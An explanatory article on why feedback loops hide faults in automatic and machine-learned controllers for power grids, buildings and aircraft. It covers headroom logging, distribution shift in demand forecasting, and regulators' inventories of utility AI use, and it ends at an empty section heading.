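# Monitoring AI controllers whose contribution is invisible until they fail

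## What automatic controllers do and why their work goes unseen

An automatic controller is a device or program that keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or the frequency of a power grid, close to a target without a person adjusting anything. Power stations, refineries and cold stores have relied on them for generations, and most still follow a fixed formula or hand-written rules. Operators have recently begun to add machine learning, which is software that engineers fit to past data instead of specifying its behaviour by hand. This makes controllers harder to supervise, which was already difficult because a controller that has lost the ability to do its job, but has not yet needed it, leaves the same uneventful record as one that works.

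### The control loop

In a dairy that pasteurises milk at 72 °C, a thermometer in the pipe, the *sensor*, measures the milk's temperature as it leaves the heater. The *controller* compares the reading with the target of 72 °C, the *setpoint*, and adjusts a steam valve, the *actuator*, to close the gap. A delivery of colder milk is a *disturbance*, an outside change that pushes the temperature off target. The reading drops, so the controller opens the valve, and the extra steam warms the milk again. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, comparing and acting a *control loop*, and here it repeats every second or so.

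The usual formula inside the controller is short:

valve opening = K₁ × (present gap) + K₂ × (sum of all past gaps)

The gap is the setpoint minus the reading, and engineers choose the constants K₁ and K₂ when they set up the plant. The first term responds quickly to the gap, while the second keeps moving the valve for as long as any gap remains, so the milk returns to exactly 72 °C whether the tanker's load was slightly cold or very cold. Once the loop has settled, you can no longer tell from the temperature how cold the load was.

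A *learned controller* is a controller whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. The term also covers forecasters and schedulers that are fitted in the same way and feed a controller. A learned controller's *baseline controller* is the conventional formula or rule that it replaces, adjusts or falls back to.

### Four places where AI enters

AI can forecast a disturbance, schedule the equipment that will respond to it, choose the setpoints that conventional control loops then hold, or move the actuators directly. Grid operators have published far more about forecasting and scheduling than about the other two uses.

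Forecasting is the best documented of these tasks. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on Great Britain's grid, uses a tool called Quartz Solar to predict how much power the country's solar panels will produce. According to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, the tool combines machine learning with satellite images and weather data, refines its forecasts every minute and looks up to 36 hours ahead. The control room uses these forecasts to decide how much generation to hold in reserve. Older methods relied on weather predictions that arrived only every few hours and often missed fast changes in cloud. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that built the tool, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that the tool halved large errors and is 2.8 times more accurate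 than NESO's previous solar forecasts.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load and has two machine-learning forecasters of its own. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how they predict the charge left in grid batteries and the demand of large customers with flexible consumption for the next two hours, the next day and the next week. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of model. A separate neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather.

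Scheduling means deciding in advance which equipment will run and how much will be held in reserve. MISO, which runs the grid and the power market across much of the central United States, matches its reserve requirements to the risk predicted by learned models. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026), a paper from the grid engineers' association CIGRE, describes how these models predict "net uncertainty", which combines errors in demand and renewable forecasts with generator outages, swings in the power exchanged with neighbouring grids, and transmission constraints. MISO's markets then buy energy and reserve together, both a day ahead and in real time. The paper reports production experience with one product, Short-Term Reserve, and credits it with more efficient commitment of generators.

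The methods such models replace can be very coarse. NESO describes a calculation that set Britain's reserve volumes twice a year, when the clocks changed, and a proof-of-concept model meant to set them from the latest system data instead. NESO has also begun work on dispatch, the ongoing instructions to generators on how much to produce. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a partnership with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, to bring AI into those control-room decisions. Volta is an innovation programme, and it does not establish that a learned model dispatches British power stations today.

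The familiar example of a learned model choosing setpoints is Google's data-centre cooling system, which is outside the grid. The model picks the targets and the plant's local controls carry them out. Public documents contain fewer examples of learned models acting directly. ERCOT lists real-time frequency and voltage control among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward. Its account of its own systems covers only the forecasters, which it already runs, and a detector of market-price anomalies, which it was still developing. In the process industries, Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, and the chemical maker JSR reported in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column for 35 days.

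ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because a model's output is hard to explain to the engineers who must rely on it. ERCOT must also meet the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which limit its use of cloud computing. Private factories do not answer to that regulator and face little pressure to publish, so the scarcity of documented cases is weak evidence about how many exist.

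### Why success leaves no trace

A dairy's temperature chart that shows a flat line at 72 °C at the end of a night shift doesn't show how much the controller did. The incoming milk may have varied a great deal and the controller corrected for it, or the milk may have arrived at a steady temperature and a valve fixed in one position would have worked as well.

To tell them apart, the operator would need the *counterfactual*: what the physical system would have done without the controller. The controller's contribution on a given night is a difference,

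contribution = (deviation from target without the controller) − (deviation with it)

and the plant records only the second term. Measuring the first directly would mean switching the controller off and spoiling milk. The arithmetic also has an awkward consequence for staff. The better the controller, the closer the recorded term stays to zero, and the less an operator learns from years of watching it about what the plant does when left alone.

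How hard it is to see an AI's contribution depends on where the AI sits. A forecast's accuracy is easy to check, because someone can later compare the predicted solar output with what the panels produced. Its value to the grid is harder to measure. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reports Open Climate Fix's estimate that Quartz Solar saves £30 million a year by reducing the reserve NESO needs. That saving is the difference between what NESO spends on reserve now and what it would have spent in the same weather with the old forecasts, so it depends on assumptions about how the control room would have behaved. The estimate may be sound, but it comes from the tool's developer, and the accuracy figures alone could not confirm it. The same applies to the £368 million in reduced balancing and reserve costs that NESO's *Regional Dynamic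 Reserve Setting* attributes to an earlier phase of work.

Schedules and setpoints don't get even the partial check that a forecast gets. If a learned scheduler commits twelve generators and the evening passes without a problem, nobody finds out whether ten would have been enough, or whether the baseline controller would have picked the same twelve. Similarly, when a controller moves valves directly, nobody sees what a different sequence of movements would have done.

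### Standby functions and silent degradation

The temperature loop in the dairy is a *continuous function*, which means it acts all the time. Pasteurisers also have a diversion valve, which sends milk back for reheating if it leaves the heater too cold. Diversion is a *standby function*, which acts only when a rare event requires it. As long as the milk is hot enough, a jammed valve looks the same as a working one. The better the temperature loop works, the less often the milk is too cold, and the less evidence there is about whether the valve works.

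Power grids also combine continuous and standby functions. Controllers continuously adjust generation to hold frequency, while reserves wait. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes reserve as power that the control room procures in advance and that remains "on standby until needed". A learned model that sizes this reserve runs every day, so it looks like a continuous function, but it is tested hardest only when a large shortfall uses up the reserve. A year without such a shortfall provides little evidence about whether the model set the reserve high enough.

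When the dairy's controller loses power, the temperature strays and an alarm sounds, usually within minutes. Other failures are harder to notice. *Silent degradation* is the loss of a controller's or component's ability to do its job with no visible change in the result it is judged by. Suppose the steam valve wears until it can open only 60 per cent of the way. Ordinary milk needs it only 50 per cent open, so the temperature chart stays flat. But the plant has lost most of its *headroom*, the distance an actuator or reserve can still go before it reaches its limit. The wear may not show until the coldest tanker of the winter arrives and its milk needs the valve more than 60 per cent open.

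Forecasting systems can also get worse without anyone noticing. If Quartz Solar's errors grew, NESO's control room could hold more reserve to cover them. The power would stay on, and only someone who compared past forecasts with actual output would know the reason for the extra cost.

ERCOT's real-time market depends on security-constrained economic dispatch, a conventional program that sets generators' output and the price of power. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies came from wrong input data. Its rule-based checks were slow and prone to error, and some problems could go undetected for over six months. Although the fault was in the inputs rather than a decline in the program itself, the lesson for supervision applies directly to learned schedulers, since one working from the same bad data would also keep producing plausible schedules.

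Wear, jammed valves and bad inputs therefore threaten learned and conventional controllers alike. Learned controllers are also especially prone to getting worse without any part breaking. A model that nobody retrains keeps giving the same answer to the same input while the plant around it changes, for example when an operator adds batteries, a customer moves production to the night, or someone replaces a heat exchanger. The resulting difference between the conditions in the training data and those the controller now encounters is called *distribution shift*. Changed conditions also make fixed formulas perform worse, but an engineer can work out from a formula how it will respond to a reading it has never received, which is much harder with a large neural network. ERCOT writes that staff must continuously create and tune models because the grid is evolving, sometimes very fast.

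The usual precautions include *shadow mode*, in which engineers run a controller on live data and record its decisions without carrying them out. They also include a *fallback*, which is the controller or procedure that takes over when engineers remove the learned controller.

### How little regulators know about current use

An outsider who wanted to check any of this would first have to find the systems, and until recently regulators had little information to help them do so. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into what its officials regard as a new kind of risk, covering gas, water and electric companies. Utilities must report on their use of AI twice a year, and the first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their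 AI use* (2026). The article describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. National Grid, a large utility affected by the requirement, said it would supply the inventory of its AI use.

The applications that prompted New York's decision to monitor utilities' use of AI are mostly outside the control loop. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Only outage modelling resembles the forecasting used in control rooms.

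The News International reports that each utility must explain how it uses AI and what kind of model it uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. Commission staff raised concerns about privacy and fabricated output. Regulators were also concerned about dependence, and Walton (2026) quotes their phrase in the headline *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. But the reported filing requirements do not cover how a system's performance has changed since installation or how the utility would manage without it. The commission's order may require more than the press accounts describe. If it does not, a utility could file the same entry, such as "machine learning, solar forecasting", for a model in good condition and for one whose errors had doubled.

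Inventories that organisations compile about themselves also tend to be incomplete. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) describes this problem in New York's state agencies. A State Comptroller audit in April 2025 found that the state's guidance, as of late 2024, left agencies ill-equipped to identify AI, and it predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses. Utilities employ more engineers than most agencies do, but they can easily overlook a forecasting model that arrives inside a supplier's software package.

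Connecticut may ask for more. On 13 October 2026, its attorney general, William Tong, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI, as Roman (2026) reported in *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* calls the extent of AI use in Connecticut's utility operations "unclear", although Avangrid and Eversource, two of the companies, have mentioned AI publicly. The proposed scope extends to the control loop and includes load forecasting, the operation of the grid, power plants and water treatment, and systems from outside vendors. The petitioners want to know each system's objective, level of human oversight and governing policies, but their request, as published, does not specify a record of performance over time. The petition's supporting examples are failures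 that were visible afterwards, including California wildfires that grew ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast.

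## How feedback hides a worsening fault

If a regulator asked a utility how well a controller had performed, the utility would probably send a chart of the controlled temperature, pressure or frequency. That chart is a poor guide to the condition of the equipment, because a control loop corrects for a worn valve just as it corrects for a cold tanker of milk. Simple algebra shows how much of a fault disappears from the chart and where engineers can look for it instead.

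### The algebra of a control loop

Suppose that a plant's output y, such as the temperature of a room, depends on the controller's command u and on a disturbance d:

y = Pu + d

P is the plant's response, meaning how far the output moves for each unit of command. The simplest controller makes its command proportional to the gap between the setpoint r and the output:

u = C(r − y)

Putting the controller's formula into the plant's gives y = PC(r − y) + d. Collecting the terms in y gives (1 + PC)y = PCr + d, and therefore

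y = [PC/(1 + PC)] × r + [1/(1 + PC)] × d

Feedback divides the disturbance's effect on the output by 1 + PC, where PC is called the *loop gain*. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same expression, and Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, calls the factor 1/(1 + PC) the loop's sensitivity function.

With a loop gain of 50, a disturbance of 10 degrees moves the output by 10/51, or about 0.2 degrees. If a fault halves the plant's response P, the loop gain drops to 25 and the same disturbance moves the output by 10/26, or about 0.4 degrees. The room is only about 0.2 degrees further from its target, even though the equipment has lost half its strength.

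The command changes far more. Measured from the setpoint, it equals −Cd/(1 + PC). If C is 50, the healthy plant, with P = 1, needs a command of −9.8 and the damaged plant needs −19.2, so a plot of the command would show it almost doubling.

That doubling doesn't depend on the formula inside the controller. The plant's equation rearranges to u = (y − d)/P, so any controller that holds y steady while P halves must double the part of its command that cancels the disturbance. This includes neural networks, so the argument also applies to learned controllers that drive equipment directly.

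The calculation treats P and C as plain numbers, which suits slow changes. Real loops correct slow disturbances better than fast ones, so gradual wear is easier to miss than a sudden break. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states that, in general, feedback weakens a fault's effect and makes the fault harder to detect.

### Integral action and the actuator's limit

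Most industrial controllers also add up past gaps, as the dairy's controller does with its K₂ term. This *integral action* removes even the 0.4 degrees in any loop that settles, as Lund University's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) explains. A slow fault then causes no lasting change in the output as long as the actuator can move further.

Suppose an air-conditioning unit's chilled-water valve is 50 per cent open on an ordinary day, and its heat exchanger fouls, losing 2 per cent of its remaining effectiveness each month. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening multiplied by the effectiveness, the valve must be 50/0.98ⁿ per cent open after n months to provide the same cooling. That reaches 100 per cent at about month 34. On a hot day that needs 30 per cent more cooling, the valve must be 65/0.98ⁿ per cent open, which reaches 100 per cent at about month 21.

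| Month | Opening needed, ordinary day | Opening needed, hot day | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% | At setpoint |
| 12 | 64% | 83% | At setpoint |
| 21 | 76% | 99% | At setpoint |
| 24 | 81% | 106% | Too warm on hot days |
| 34 | 99% | 129% | Too warm on hot days |
| 36 | 103% | 135% | Too warm every day |

Until the valve runs out of travel, the temperature chart looks the same as it did when the exchanger was clean. But the valve's remaining travel shrinks every month, so tracking it reveals the fouling earlier.

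On an ordinary day in month 21, the valve still has 24 percentage points of travel left, but the extra cooling for a hot day now takes 23 of them, up from 15 when the exchanger was clean. Engineers should measure headroom against the hardest day the plant has to survive. If operators have also cut the plant's other safety margins because the record showed so few problems, there will be less protection on that day.

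Once the valve is fully open, the loop is *saturated*, and further disturbances reach the room at full strength. Integral action keeps adding to the sum of past gaps during saturation unless the controller switches it off, and the output then overshoots when the loop recovers, according to teaching material from Toronto Metropolitan University. This is called *windup*. A room with a fouled exchanger could be too warm in the afternoon and too cold in the evening, and a technician who answered the evening complaint might suspect the thermostat rather than the exchanger.

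Real exchangers are less regular than this example. Veronica (2010), in *Detecting Cooling Coil Fouling Automatically*, found that the effect of fouling varies with operating conditions. The last part of a valve's travel also usually adds less cooling than the first, so a real valve could reach its limit before month 34.

### Headroom as a measurement

To use a valve position as a warning, engineers need to know what position a healthy unit would need under the same conditions. Kelly and Bushby (2014), in *Detecting Faults in Building Air Handling Units*, developed a method for comparing a unit with a healthy one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software first learns how the unit behaves without faults. It then calculates the air temperature that a healthy unit would produce at the controller's current valve position or water flow. If that temperature is much lower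 than the setpoint, the real unit is getting less cooling than it should from that valve position or flow.

The learned description of the healthy unit has errors, so Kelly and Bushby counted only differences of at least 1.3 °C as faults. With this threshold, they could detect fouling that removed more than 15 per cent of the exchanger's capacity. The exchanger in the example above passes that point in about month 8, more than a year before the room would first overheat on a hot day. Their results come from equations rather than a working building, and they recommended laboratory tests as the next step.

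A field case in the trade press shows the same reasoning with simpler tools. Engineered Systems' *Commissioning Trend Log Analysis II* describes a room that stayed very steady at its 70°F setpoint. The chilled-water valve was 35 to 40 per cent open, yet the air left the unit about 5°F warmer than it entered. A hot-water valve was leaking even though its control signal was zero, and the cooling was partly cancelling the unwanted heat. Anyone checking only the room's temperature would have thought the system was performing very well.

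### A biased sensor

With a sensor error, by contrast, the reading looks right but the true value is wrong. If a thermometer reads too high by an amount n, the controller drives the reading toward the setpoint, which moves the true temperature by −PC/(1 + PC) × n. With a loop gain of 50, a thermometer that reads 2.8 °C too high leaves the room about 2.7 °C too cold. With integral action, the room becomes the full 2.8 °C too cold. A high loop gain suppresses disturbances but reproduces sensor errors almost exactly, a conflict that Chen lists among the basic trade-offs of feedback. In the dairy, a thermometer that read 2 °C too high would hold the milk at 70 °C while the chart showed 72 °C.

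In Chen's equations, a disturbance and a sensor error both affect the controller's command through the same factor, −C/(1 + PC). So an engineer who sees the command drift knows that something has changed, but needs another measurement to tell a faulty thermometer from a change in the load.

In *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit*, Castro, Schein and colleagues (2003) compared two identical air handlers in Iowa on the same January day, after altering the calibration of one unit's supply-air sensor so that it read 2.8 °C too high. The biased unit let in more outdoor air to make its supply air colder. In the morning, when it was between −12 °C and 0 °C outside, a small amount of extra air was enough, so the two units' damper commands were nearly the same. The commands diverged only when the afternoon grew warmer.

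A second thermometer gave a much clearer result. In the healthy unit, the supply air read about 2.5 °C warmer than the mixed air upstream, because the fan adds heat. In the biased unit, the difference was about 5 °C. This check compares two sensors that should agree or differ by a known amount. It requires no knowledge of the controller, so it works equally well when the controller is learned.

### A learned controller that compensates for failing equipment

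Designers often want a controller to keep working on damaged equipment, and learned controllers can be good at this. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a controller that kept learning as a simulated aircraft fuel system deteriorated. Performance declined more slowly than with all the valves left open or all left closed, though these are weak baselines because neither involves active control. More important for maintenance staff, the controller adapted without a fault detector. Earlier designs needed a detector or a performance monitor to trigger adaptation, and an alarm from either could also have alerted staff that the equipment needed repair.

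Other designs estimate the size of the fault while running. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Steam Temperature in HRSG Superheater under Actuator Fault* (2025) describes a controller for steam generators heated by gas turbine exhaust. The controller estimates how much of its effect a spray valve has lost and compensates. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to drones, estimating actuator and sensor faults and cancelling them before they spread through the control loop. Both designs already produce the fault estimate that a maintenance engineer would want, and storing it takes little effort. If nobody stores it, less evidence of the fault remains the better the compensation works.

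A learned controller with several actuators can also make headroom harder to read. A fixed loop that controls one valve has to open it further to compensate for a fault, but a learned controller might shift work from a failing pump to a healthy one, so that no single command rises much. Engineers then need to monitor the combined headroom of the group, or its total energy use for a given load.

### A baseline loop that compensates for a failing learned controller

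The learned controller can also be failing while a conventional loop underneath compensates for it. How much of the fault that loop hides depends on how the two are connected.

Suppose the learned controller adds a correction v to the baseline controller's command, so that u = C(r − y) + v. An error in v enters the plant as a disturbance does, and the loop divides its effect by 1 + PC. With P equal to 1 and a loop gain of 50, an error of 10 units in v moves the output by about 0.2, so the model could become useless with hardly any change in the temperature.

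If the learned controller chooses the setpoint r instead, the baseline loop follows a bad choice almost exactly, because r reaches the output multiplied by PC/(1 + PC), or 50/51. Other loops may then compensate for the bad choice. For example, if a model sets the chilled-water temperature too high, the chiller supplies water at that temperature, the valves in each room open further, and the occupants stay comfortable. The only sign of the mistake is that the valves have less room left to open.

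Recent heating and cooling projects often use the setpoint arrangement. In the month-long trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller sent indoor temperature setpoints to the heat pump manufacturer's own controller. The controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a thermostat's setpoint within a fixed comfort range. The range is a sensible protection, but it also hides how far the model's output goes beyond the limits. If the upper limit is 24 °C, an output of 40 °C has the same effect on the building as an output of 24 °C.

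Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this the "filter-masking problem" and measured it in simulated buildings. Each controller proposed an action, which two protective layers could change before it reached the building, and Wang recorded every change. A neural network trained to copy safe past actions tied for the best comfort score but needed more correction than any other controller. One layer, which kept commands close to combinations seen in past data, made 85 per cent of that correction.

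Wang then switched the guard off. Another network, trained partly to reduce the energy use predicted by a learned model, had averaged 586 kWh a day with the guard on. Without it, the simulated energy use reached 2.6 million kWh. No heating plant for a building of that size could use so much, so the network's commands must have been far outside the range where the simulation made sense, and nobody could have known this from the guarded results.

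### China Airlines Flight 006

A China Airlines flight in 1985 is a clear documented case of a controller masking a growing problem. On 19 February, the Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

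The remaining engines pushed unevenly, which tended to roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by steering left with the ailerons and spoilers, movable surfaces on the wings. It could not use the rudder, which pilots are supposed to trim against uneven thrust. At 10:12:30 the autopilot was holding the control wheel about 7° to the left. The angle grew to about 20° by 10:13:10 and reached 22.9°, the autopilot's limit, at 10:13:43. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept a slight and almost constant bank to the left, and its heading changed by only about 4° between 10:11 and 10:14.

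The autopilot had no headroom left and could no longer stop the aircraft from rolling. The wings passed through level at 10:13:58, and by 10:14:33 the aircraft was banking 23° to the right. When the captain disengaged the autopilot at 10:14:50, the bank was 64°. The aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain stabilised it. Two people suffered serious injuries.

In the loop algebra, the bank angle was the output and the wheel's angle was the command. Apart from the falling airspeed, the wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was worsening, and the captain's regular instrument scan did not include it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". A gauge comparing the wheel's angle with the autopilot's limit would have shown about a third of the range in use at 10:12:30 and all of it 73 seconds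 later.

Masking explains only part of the accident. The attitude display showed the roll after 10:13:43, but the captain was watching the airspeed and missed it for about a minute. The NTSB gave his preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two recent flights without a similar result. The remedy in the training manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and only then re-engage the autopilot, which restores the autopilot's control margin.

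The autopilot was conventional, but the sequence would be the same for a learned controller that held the bank angle with the same limited authority.

### What to log, and when it fails to warn

The most useful record is each actuator's effort: the command, the position it reached, and the load at the time. Engineers need the load to compare readings from different times, since a valve 70 per cent open in August may be in better condition than one 60 per cent open in April. They need both command and position because the two can differ, as they did with the leaking hot-water valve.

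Time spent at limits is easier to collect, but it gives a later warning. On ordinary days, the valve in the cooling example spends no time fully open until month 34. The record should also include time spent at software limits. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system that lets a valve command change by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. A controller trying to open a closed valve fully would be held to that limit for several cycles while the valve was still less than half open.

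When a learned controller works above or beside a conventional one, engineers should also record what it proposed and what the equipment finally received. Ali and colleagues score their learned controller partly on how often its valve commands reach a limit and how far they differ from the existing building system's. The controller has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, so these figures can't yet show whether the protective layers would hide a decline in service. Wang's results suggest recording each layer's corrections separately, because a total doesn't show which layer made them.

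Any of these records can fail to reveal a fault under light loads. Castro and colleagues' biased sensor barely affected the dampers on a freezing morning. Kelly and Bushby calculated that, at one common setpoint, a recirculation damper stuck 40 per cent open would be hard to detect when the outdoor air was between about 0.5 °C and 7 °C. They expected changes in the weather to expose most such faults eventually, but thought an inlet damper stuck more than half open would probably escape detection. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Self Correcting HVAC Controls* (2009) warns that passive detection, which relies on normal operation, may be impossible under some conditions.

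The measurement of effort can be wrong. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed near Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Its right thrust lever had stuck, and the left one moved further back to compensate. According to FlightGlobal, the autothrottle had a monitor that was meant to detect uneven thrust from the position of the spoilers and disengage the autothrottle. Investigators found that the monitor acted late because its input understated the spoiler angle, according to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*.

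The reward used to train the controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* penalises excessive saturation, which protects equipment. But a controller trained this way might learn to relax the setpoint as the plant weakens, and the record of time spent at limits would then show no problem. Engineers would have to log the setpoints as well to notice.

A system can become unstable before its actuators reach their limits. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew a small four-rotor drone with parts of its propeller blades cut away (*Early warning signals for loss of control*, 2025). With 10 per cent of a blade missing, the drone followed nearly the same path as an undamaged one. At 15 per cent it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30 per cent it lost control consistently, as the rotor speeds began to oscillate violently.

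The team looked for a warning in the rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's effort. They measured how closely each reading resembled the one before it, since a system nearing instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Across 247 flights, this resemblance grew with the damage. A randomly chosen value from the damaged drone was higher than one from the healthy drone 59 per cent of the time at 10 per cent damage and 76 per cent of the time at 15 per cent damage, where chance would give 50 per cent. The trend is real, but you can tell little from a single flight with light damage, and deciding when such a signal should trigger an alarm is a separate statistical problem.

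van Beers and colleagues point out that the signal does not show how far away the loss of control is or what is causing it. It also needs a reference from healthy operation, as Kelly and Bushby's method does. Engineers have to record that reference when the equipment is new or freshly serviced, because a reference taken from a plant that has already deteriorated would make the damage look normal.

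## How learned controllers go out of date

A reference recorded from a healthy machine is useful only while conditions resemble those at the time of recording. Learned controllers have the same weakness because engineers fit their *parameters*, the numbers that determine their behaviour, to data from a particular period. A later change in the weather, the equipment, the sensors or the owner's aims can cause distribution shift.

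The remedy depends on which of these has changed. Retraining on newer data can update a model for a colder winter or an extra pump, but no sensor will record that the owner now cares more about the electricity bill than about comfort.

### Weather and demand outside the training data

A demand model has little relevant data when the weather is more extreme than anything in its records. In December 2022 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, had a 9 per cent error in its peak forecasts for a winter storm. S&P Global quotes SPP's spokesperson, who blamed extreme wind chill "without adequate historical data". Less unusual weather can also be hard to model. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, listed the winter's first cold spell as a modelling challenge in its *Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

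PJM made a larger forecasting error in January 2026. On 22 January, it forecast a record winter peak of 147 GW for the morning of the 27th, according to its *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). Gas generators needed their instructions for that whole period by 9 a.m. on the 23rd, so PJM had to act on the early forecast. The 27th turned out 6 °F (3.3 °C) warmer than predicted, and demand during the cold spell peaked at 140 GW.

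Retraining the demand model would not have corrected the temperature forecast. But PJM also blamed the error on schools and government offices staying closed longer than expected, and that cause does concern the model. Schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., long after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for the next day's forecast. Remote work has also made closures more common, so demand during old snowstorms is a poorer guide to demand during new ones. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, lists temperature and closures only as possible reasons for the error.

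Monthly averages can hide days with large forecast errors. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put PJM's average hourly error for January at 1.73 per cent, but its peak-hour forecasts were about 4 to 8 per cent too high on the 20th, 27th and 28th. On the 20th, the day after a holiday, demand was lower than expected even though the weather was colder, so warm weather can't explain that error.

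### Demand forecasting in the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 changed demand much more abruptly. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured the effect on the type of model that the French electricity company EDF mainly used for forecasting. The model adds together fitted curves for temperature, time of year and other influences. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and then gave it observed temperatures, so bad weather forecasts caused none of the error below.

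| Method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | Mid-March to mid-April | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Slow updating | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Slow updating, told of the lockdown | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Refitting on recent French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted blend of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

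The dates and temperatures entering the model were ordinary, but the amount of electricity people used on a given date at a given temperature had changed, as every day came to resemble a Saturday. A check on the weather and calendar inputs would have found nothing wrong, though the previous day's demand, which was also an input, would soon have looked odd. For a scheduler that receives the forecast, the same event is a change in inputs, so the type of shift depends on which component an engineer is examining.

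The updating method in the table is a *Kalman filter*, a standard way to revise estimates as measurements arrive. On its slow setting, it barely helped until the team supplied the lockdown's start date. That information cut its error to 2.79 per cent by making it give much less weight to what it had learned before. A faster setting reached 3.66 per cent without the date.

The team tried to correct its forecasts for France using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this correction cut the typical error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected model's error was about twice that of the original. A crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09 per cent in the first month, but adding it to the blend cut the blend's error from 3.01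 to 2.54 per cent, because it was too low when the other forecasts were too high.

Grid operators also changed their methods. In New England, demand fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and forecasters could no longer rely on past Mondays in March to predict the next one. They adjusted a forecast that assumed no pandemic, using data from the previous days and weeks, according to ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). New York's operator compared a separate "COVID Model" with its production model, did extra training and tracked how demand's response to weather was changing, according to Alonge and Edelson's *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (2020).

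These corrections could go out of date too. By summer, New England's demand was still lower than expected on mild days but sometimes higher on hot, humid ones. ISO New England's *Checking in on consumer demand during the pandemic* (2020) attributes the higher demand mainly to air conditioning in homes, on top of use in reopened offices. Anyone still subtracting 3 to 5 per cent would have underestimated demand on the days when the grid was under most strain.

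Adaptive methods later won a public contest for forecasting demand after the first lockdowns. The winning entry, described in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021), used Kalman filters to adapt several kinds of forecasting model. It also used a variant that estimates, as it runs, how uncertain and changeable conditions are, so it depends less on someone flagging an abrupt change.

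### A disconnected power line

A change in the plant alters what a controller's commands do. Wear and fouling change the plant slowly, while a new chiller or a disconnected power line changes it immediately. The effect of losing a line is the easiest to measure, because engineers can calculate the correct answer before and after the loss.

*Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested learned models that estimate the current in every line of a grid from its generation and demand. Control rooms need this calculation constantly, since a grid must be able to survive the loss of any single line. The conventional method solves the physical equations for whichever lines are connected, with negligible error, but it is slow on large grids. Learned models can be about 145 times faster.

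The team trained the models on intact grids and then disconnected one line at random. On a test grid with 14 nodes, the best model's mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 1.467, a factor of about 29. On a grid with 118 nodes, the error of the model that had been most accurate on the intact network rose from 0.113 to 7.897, a factor of about 70. That model became the second worst of five, so accuracy in normal operation would have been a poor basis for choosing one. Because these are squared errors, the typical error in a line's current grew about fivefold on the smaller grid and eightfold on the larger one.

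Training on examples with missing lines largely fixed the problem. When about one training example in ten had a line missing, the best 14-node model's error on new disconnections fell from 1.467 to 0.078. A newer model, *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), also remains accurate when two lines are out. Its average voltage error on the 14-node grid rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent of nominal voltage.

The weakness comes from gaps in the training data, not from a fixed limit of neural networks. Engineers can list a grid's lines and simulate the loss of each one, but they can't list every battery, factory and data centre that will connect over the next ten years.

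### Changes in measurement and in the goal

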